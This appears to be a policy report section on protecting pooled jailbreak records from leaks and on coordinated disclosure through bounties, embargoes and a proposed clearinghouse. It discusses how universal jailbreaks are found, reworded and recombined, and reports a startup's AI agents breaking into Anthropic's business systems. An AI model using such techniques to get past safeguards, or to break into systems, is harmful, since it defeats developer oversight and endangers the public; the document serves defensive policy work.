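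### Would attackers have found it anyway?

A leak does little harm if attackers were about to discover the same flaw. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied how often this happens, using a private research group's records from 2002 to 2016 of more than 200 flaws and the tools for exploiting them. In a typical 90-day period, other people found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws the group was keeping secret. The figure was 5.76% in a typical year and 40% over the whole 14 years. The tools remained useful for an average of 6.9 years.

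At the yearly rate, outsiders would discover about six of a group's 100 secret flaws in a year. A thief who stole the collection would therefore get mostly flaws that the public would not otherwise have learned about that year. Schneier's count fits this pattern, since four of the five flaws unfixed at the time of the theft stayed hidden until the NSA warned Microsoft.

Both sources miss discoveries that people kept to themselves, so the true rates of rediscovery are higher. They also cover a period before AI models could find software flaws in large numbers, so the rates are probably higher still today.

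The harm from a leaked jailbreak depends on the model it works on. FAR.AI easily found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in its test, so leaking one more would help an attacker very little. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a leaked prompt that worked on either could save an attacker months of expert work. A pool should therefore focus its security effort on the few records of jailbreaks that beat strong safeguards, and can protect the rest less strictly.

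### How a leaked jailbreak differs from a leaked software flaw

WannaCry spread because each computer's owner had to install Microsoft's fix, and many had not. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can repair it for every user at once. A leaked prompt may then be dangerous for only hours or days, unless the jailbreak exposes a fundamental weakness that takes months to correct.

Fixing a model is less reliable than fixing software. A good software patch removes the underlying flaw, but a classifier that blocks a leaked prompt may miss reworded versions, and an attacker can have a language model write hundreds of them. A large leaked collection is especially useful for writing new attacks because the attacker can compare many successful prompts, learn what they have in common and combine techniques. If the collection also includes root causes and fixes, the attacker learns which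 defences to get past.

Developers cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a leaked jailbreak prompt may work on those copies for as long as anyone keeps them. The leak mostly helps people who lack the skill to remove the model's refusals by retraining it.

Fixing a jailbreak also can't undo what attackers have already learned from it. Someone who gets instructions for a nerve agent in the hour before a fix still has them afterwards, so a short delay can matter more for jailbreaks of this kind than for most software flaws.

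Attackers can also switch models, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out. If a leaked prompt works on six models and five developers fix theirs within a day, the prompt remains useful until the sixth developer does the same.

### Members as targets

Two cases from autumn 2026 show that people already try to obtain leading developers' secrets. In one, Cathedral, a security startup, sent AI agents to break into Anthropic's business systems after its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic said the agents reached no source code or model weights, that its monitoring had detected some of the activity, and that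 it cut off access the same day.

The internal messages are the worrying part for a pool, because engineers who receive a shared prompt may discuss it in an ordinary chat channel or paste it into meeting notes. An intruder could then read it without accessing the system where the company officially stores it.

Prosecutors say the other case involves an insider. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. An engineer was arrested on October 9 on a charge of trying to intercept conversations, and OpenAI fired him. The company said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices, but no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data (The Korea Times, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026).

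Neither company has said that pooled jailbreak data was involved. But a hidden microphone would defeat most of the tools for tracing leaks, because someone who overhears a description of a jailbreak doesn't open a file or copy its marked wording.

### Keeping less and sharing less

The simplest way to limit a leak is to store less data. If a pool receives 20 prompts a month and keeps them all, someone who breaks in after three years gets 720. If the pool deletes each prompt after two months, the intruder gets about 40. The linux-distros list limits its exposure in a similar way by keeping flaws secret for at most two weeks.

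Deletion has a drawback because developers need old prompts to check whether old weaknesses have returned in new models. The pool could keep an archive on a computer with no network connection and run those tests itself. It should also keep prompts that have no fix yet, since defenders need them to develop one.

A promise to delete data needs testing. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique fake password, key or web address. If anyone tried to use one, he would know that somebody had seen the prompt. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords* reports that data leaked from at least three providers and that thieves tried some of the keys within hours. According to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*, some of the fake web addresses received visits days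 later, even though Moore had chosen a setting meant to prevent storage.

The test doesn't show that all AI providers leak, and many of the failures involved intermediaries that pass requests on. Still, a member that uses an outside service to write variants of a shared prompt could unknowingly expose it. Members should do this work on their own computers, and the pool could plant decoys like Moore's to check that they do.

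Members can also share a fix instead of a prompt. For example, one member could give another a classifier that blocks jailbreaks using crossword clues, without revealing the exact clue. This works best for classifiers that read text. A classifier that examines a model's internal activations is unlikely to work on another company's model, because the two models represent text differently. Attackers who steal a classifier can test prompts against it in private until one gets through, but a leaked classifier is still less dangerous than a leaked list of prompts that already work.

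When members need the prompt, the pool can send it only to those whose models it affects. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a prompt in a given year, a prompt sent to all members of a thirty-member pool has a 45% chance of leaking that year, compared with 6% for one sent to three members. Pool staff would first have to test each prompt on every member's models to find out which ones it affects.

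The pool might encrypt its archive and divide the key among three organizations so that any two can open it together. If each organization has an independent 2% chance of having its part stolen in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two parts is about 0.12%. The protection is weaker if all three use the same supplier, and splitting the key no longer protects a prompt once an engineer opens it on an ordinary laptop.

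### A plan for the day of the leak

A pool should decide in advance what its members will do when data escapes. A workable plan might have seven steps:

1. **Close the way in before announcing anything.** Staff take the affected system offline and preserve evidence. Vendor-sec's announcement reached the intruder while he could still get back in.
2. **Warn members through a separate channel.** The thief may be reading the usual one.
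3. **Assume that everything on the system is gone.** Staff list the exposed prompts and regrade them as if they were already public.
4. **Switch on emergency filters.** Members can build these when they first receive a prompt, and make them stricter than customers would tolerate for long.
5. **Restrict what nobody can fix.** Each developer decides for itself whether to limit risky functions to users with a verified identity or withdraw the model. CNAS also suggests helping likely targets to strengthen their own security.
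6. **Search the logs.** Members look for the exposed prompts in their users' conversations, going back to the earliest possible date of the theft.
7. **Warn affected developers outside the pool.** They get the fixes first, and the prompts only if they can't repair their models without them.

Members should also agree on how sharing will resume after a leak, because those that stop contributing may not start again. They could keep sharing general warnings and fixes but withhold full prompts until an outside expert has checked the repaired system.

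Members can rehearse the plan with a harmless invented jailbreak, such as a phrase that makes their test models reply with a bread recipe. The pool's staff announce a mock leak and time how long each company takes to block the phrase. If five companies finish within a day and the sixth needs nine, the pool should help the sixth respond faster before a real leak happens. Until it does, the pool should send that company fixes instead of the most dangerous prompts.

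## When should jailbreaks and incidents be disclosed on purpose?

A pool's records can become public through a leak, but developers and researchers can also publish what they know deliberately. For software flaws, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected companies first and the public after a fix or a deadline. Until then, everyone agrees to keep the flaw secret, which is called an embargo. Some AI developers accept this compromise for flaws in their software but not for most jailbreaks.

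### The case for secrecy

Developers need time to repair a model before attackers learn how to break it, which justifies an embargo but not permanent silence. Many repairs take days or weeks, and only a jailbreak that exposes a fundamental weakness should take months to fix.

A jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on other companies' models. As with a leak, this matters most when those models are otherwise well defended.

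Even after every developer has a fix, attackers can reword an old prompt until it works again. That is a good reason to keep the exact wording secret for longer than a general description of the technique.

### The case for publication

Supporters of publication argue that it forces companies to act. Publishing a technique is clearly not enough by itself, since the techniques that broke Grok and Gemini in FAR.AI's test were already public. Publishing a result that names a company may put more pressure on it. But companies can also be pressured without telling attackers anything. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's private report to officials was enough to get the model withdrawn and a new classifier built.

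Publishing jailbreaks helps independent research. FAR.AI could hardly have run its test if everyone who found a jailbreak had kept it secret. But researchers mostly need the technique and can write their own prompts.

Warning users is a weak reason to publish the most dangerous jailbreaks, because a public warning is useful only to people who can act on it. If a customer can get a bakery's chatbot to reveal recipes, the bakery can remove the recipes or switch to another model. The possible victims of a chemical attack aided by a jailbreak can't protect themselves this way, and most of them may never have used the model.

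Publication also reaches developers outside the pool, including small companies and Chinese laboratories. They would benefit, though many could receive a private warning instead. Anthropic argues that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, partly because it tells defenders what to fix. Thousands of organizations may have to install a software patch, and only a public notice can reach them all. By contrast, a few developers can repair most of the models that a jailbreak affects, so a public notice does less for defence.

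### How long should a deadline be?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a deadline for publishing a flaw and a software company that decides when to release a fix. The company typically releases the fix later than is best for society, because its customers bear part of the damage. The public body can speed up the release by shortening the deadline.

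In a simplified version, fixing a flaw in *t* days costs the developer 900/*t*, since rushing is expensive, and attackers do 1 unit of damage a day until the fix. If the developer bears a quarter of the damage, it minimizes 900/*t* + *t*/4 and takes 60 days. The total cost to society is 900/*t* + *t*, which is lowest at 30 days. Suppose also that publishing the flaw before a fix raises the damage to 9 units a day.

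| Deadline | Day of the fix | Cost of fixing | Damage before publication | Damage after publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 | 60 | 0 | 75 |
| 30 days | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| 10 days | 20 | 45 | 10 | 90 | 145 |

With a 30-day deadline, the developer finishes on day 30. Taking another day would reduce its fixing costs by about 1 but increase its share of the damage by 2.25. With a 10-day deadline, it works faster but still finishes late, and the total is almost twice as high as with no deadline.

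Deadlines can also backfire when a developer hardly cares about the damage. If the developer bears only 1% of the damage, it takes 300 days to fix the flaw without a deadline, and the total is 303. With a 30-day deadline, it fixes the flaw on day 100, but the total rises to 669 because attackers can use the published flaw for 70 days. A deadline therefore works best on developers that already have some reason to act.

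Arora and colleagues also found that giving a company longer doesn't always produce a better fix. If some users can protect themselves without a fix, the public body can set a shorter deadline, but this can leave the remaining users worse off. For example, a bank that uses an AI model might add its own filter within hours, while a small shop waits for the developer's fix.

### Outsiders who find jailbreaks

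Researchers who want to report a jailbreak responsibly may find nowhere to send it, which is one of four obstacles Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete route.

Anthropic and OpenAI take reports of weapons-related jailbreaks mainly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. Researchers must apply to join either programme.

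Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that researchers outside the bounties have nowhere safe to report such jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page links to a form for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, and the company's general bounty rules list an email address for other jailbreaks. Their complaint is much more accurate for SpaceXAI, which sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply.

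The second obstacle is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that both bounties require. Anthropic's NDA forbids participants from revealing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, while the company may publish whatever they submit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) places all prompts, outputs, findings and communications under an NDA. Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If participants published Anthropic's test questions, attackers would learn what the company checks for. But developers' need for time to fix a flaw can't justify a ban that continues after the fix.

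Anthropic waits less time before disclosing flaws it finds in other people's software. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy, it generally aims to share details publicly after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, or after a patch. A biological jailbreak can justify more secrecy than a software flaw, because nobody can retract dangerous instructions. That is a reason to withhold the prompt and the output, but a researcher could still report that the jailbreak existed and how long the repair took.

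Researchers also can't be sure they are allowed to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to report it to each company, and it promises in its general bounty rules never to restrict such reports. But those rules cover software flaws and exclude jailbreaks, and the biological bounty's NDA makes no exception for other developers. Adding one sentence to each NDA that permits researchers to warn other affected developers would remove the doubt.

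The last obstacle is that developers grade the reports themselves. Anthropic uses an internal rubric and decides the award at its sole discretion, so a researcher can't check whether a low grade was fair. The Frontier Model Forum's draft framework may help, but only with jailbreaks used for hacking. Because Anthropic's draft scale rates confidential jailbreaks lower, an NDA can make a developer's record look better even if the developer fixes nothing.

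Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that frustrated researchers may publish jailbreaks before a fix exists, or sell them. They cite largely critical comments about OpenAI's bounty on the forum Hacker News, including one from someone interested in the work but reluctant to sign an NDA. The comments show that some people object, but not how many skilled researchers stay away.

Legal risk may deter others, because testing for harmful outputs can break a developer's terms of use. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a paper in which 34 authors ask developers to protect independent researchers. Governments have taken similar steps for software. In July, American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published guidance on running a disclosure programme (*Policy Pulse*, 2026). It includes safe-harbour language, which typically promises no legal action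 against people who test in good faith.

### The developers' replies

Google leaves jailbreaks out of its reward programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for content-related issues, because its main purpose is to encourage and promptly reward reports of security flaws and abuse. Google instead asks people to report these issues through the feedback buttons in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that these buttons capture the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need for diagnosis and long-term training.

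Google is right that these details are valuable. The *FLARE-AI* survey found that developers need to know the exact model, version and means of access, while most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. But a form could also collect the other details. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's buttons, they found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad reply, and no way to track a report. The buttons may be enough for reporting one offensive reply, but they are poorly suited to reporting a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons.

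Google has also argued that such problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a classifier can block a known technique quickly while the underlying weakness remains. Slow repairs are a reason for a longer embargo, but not for Google's lack of a proper reporting channel.

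Anthropic has a more open channel for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can report one without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing, however, and Anthropic could keep asking for more time before publication, which would give it nearly as much control as an NDA. A default deadline would prevent Anthropic from delaying publication indefinitely.

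### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreak reports and pass them to every affected developer. It would work in six steps:

1. **Intake.** Researchers and users can submit jailbreaks all year. The clearinghouse checks their identity and asks them to sign an NDA that protects dangerous details but lets them discuss their work in general terms later.
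2. **Grading.** Staff apply one severity scale to every developer's models. Outside specialists check whether the output is really dangerous.
3. **Notice.** All the affected developers and the relevant government bodies hear at the same time.
4. **Embargo.** Developers get a limited period to make repairs. The clearinghouse helps them share fixes, for instance by storing data for training classifiers.
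5. **Disclosure.** The researcher can publish an account and take credit for it, and receives a bounty that participating developers fund.
6. **Statistics.** The clearinghouse publishes how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

Telling every developer at once prevents the first company to hear from gaining an advantage by keeping quiet. But it also gives the prompt to more people, so the clearinghouse would have to limit who receives it, as a pool would. It would also need enough staff to handle the reports. *Policy Pulse* reports that AI-scale disclosure is already overwhelming software maintainers, and language models could produce endless variants of one jailbreak.

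Because developers would pay for the bounties, they might press for lenient grades. They could reduce this risk by paying into a common fund several years ahead, with no say over individual awards.

Under the CNAS proposal, CAISI and the NSA would both assess jailbreaks and authorize their public disclosure. But the NSA has an interest in keeping some flaws secret, as it did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. An independent clearinghouse with a duty to inform the government seems safer than one in which the NSA decides what the public learns.

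### CERT/CC and FLARE-AI

The model for this proposal is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has collected reports of software flaws, helped the affected companies coordinate fixes, and then published advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. CERT/CC already accepts reports about AI systems, but many AI researchers don't know about it.

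FLARE-AI, the open-source tool for sending one report to several organizations, has six required questions and up to about 30 in all, and suggests recipients based on the answers. One possible recipient is CERT/CC, where experts review the report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

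| | CERT/CC | FLARE-AI | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people can report | Vulnerabilities | Any flaw or incident | Any flaw or incident | Any flaw or incident |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Required answers | 13 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Shares or coordinates reports with other organizations | Yes | Yes, with a few so far | No | Yes |
| Route to public disclosure | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

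FLARE-AI handles only part of a clearinghouse's job. It doesn't grade a jailbreak, set an embargo or check a repair. It also doesn't store reports centrally, which avoids creating a valuable target for thieves but means it can't produce reliable statistics on how long developers take.

Developers have helped with the system's design, but it is much less clear that they have joined it. The designers consulted staff from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and other companies, and several partner organizations have committed to connecting with the system. But when the demonstration launched in July 2026, it delivered reports only to "a few organizations", and Zhu and colleagues named no developer among them. A report can reach a developer through CERT/CC, but no leading developer has publicly promised to act on one by a deadline.

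### What to publish, and when

A pool doesn't have to choose between publishing a whole record and publishing nothing.

| Information | When to publish it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total number of jailbreaks and their severity | Every few months | Companies that look harder may appear less safe |
| Time each developer took to fix them | Every few months, including cases still open | An open case shows attackers where to look |
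| General account of the technique | After affected developers have fixes, or after a long deadline | Skilled attackers may rebuild the prompt |
| Full prompt | Rarely, and only when it no longer works or is already widely public | Anyone can use it or adapt it |
| Account of an incident | After the victims know and the immediate danger has ended | It may reveal private data or an unfixed flaw |

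The clearinghouse should publish the number and age of open cases along with average repair times. Suppose a developer fixes nine jailbreaks in five days each and ignores the tenth for 200 days. If the average covers only completed repairs, it is five days, and the developer has improved its record by ignoring the hardest report. The clearinghouse should also state how many people tested each model, or developers will have a reason to discourage reports.

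Some material shouldn't enter a shared pool. Just possessing images of child sexual abuse can be illegal, even when a model made them and a researcher only wants to document the failure. FLARE-AI has a question about such material at the start and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting it.

### Why incident accounts can often be public

If a bakery's chatbot emails a secret recipe to its whole mailing list, the bakery can explain what happened without repeating the recipe. Other shops learn to check what their own chatbots can send, while an attacker learns little because the incident depended on settings the bakery has since changed. Publishing a jailbreak prompt is different because the text is itself the means of attack.

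Public collections already rely on this distinction. The AI Incident Database catalogues harm from AI systems, largely from news reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, monitors press reports of AI incidents and has developed a common format for describing them. It distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could lead to incidents. Both collections can be useful without a working prompt, because readers want to know what failed, whom it affected and how often similar failures happen.

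A company can disclose specific details of an incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had found exposed Hugging Face credentials online. Other companies can use this information to check for exposed credentials of their own, and attackers can't reuse Hugging Face's credentials once Hugging Face has cancelled them. OpenAI has since introduced a framework for reporting such incidents faster and more systematically.

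Public databases can't replace a shared pool, however. They depend heavily on events that someone has made public, so they will omit most near misses, which may leave no victim to complain. Companies could publish more near misses, but many will share them only in confidence.

### When one of three developers doesn't answer

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets models from developers A, B and C to help with hacking, and she sends it to a clearinghouse. If she had first reported it to A through a bounty program like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, she might have needed A's consent to warn B and C.

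| Day | What happens | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher submits the jailbreak | Nothing |
| 3 | Staff confirm that it is serious and notify all three developers and the government, with a 30-day embargo | Nothing |
| 10 | A and B have deployed fixes, and staff test them with reworded prompts | Nothing |
| 17 | C still hasn't answered, so staff contact its executives and the cloud companies that host its model | Nothing |
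| 28 | Staff privately warn C's largest business customers | Nothing |
| 33 | The embargo ends | A and B fixed a serious jailbreak within a week, and C hasn't responded |

The clearinghouse should credit the researcher on day 33 but withhold the technique and the prompt. Publishing them might make C act faster, but C has already ignored several warnings. As the earlier calculation shows, publication can do more harm than good when a developer bears little of the damage. A and B should also withhold the details, because a blog post about their fix could show attackers how to exploit C's model.

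Naming C carries some risk because it tells attackers that C's model has a serious weakness. But if C were never named, it could avoid embarrassment by ignoring its email. Customers also need to know that C hasn't responded, so they can limit what the model can do or stop using it.

The clearinghouse could release the general technique sooner if C's model were already as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 was in FAR.AI's test. Attackers would gain little from the release, and developers outside the clearinghouse could check their own models. If C's model were well defended apart from this one flaw, the clearinghouse should keep the technique secret for longer. If the jailbreak only got a bakery's chatbot to reveal a recipe, the researcher could publish the whole prompt on day 33.
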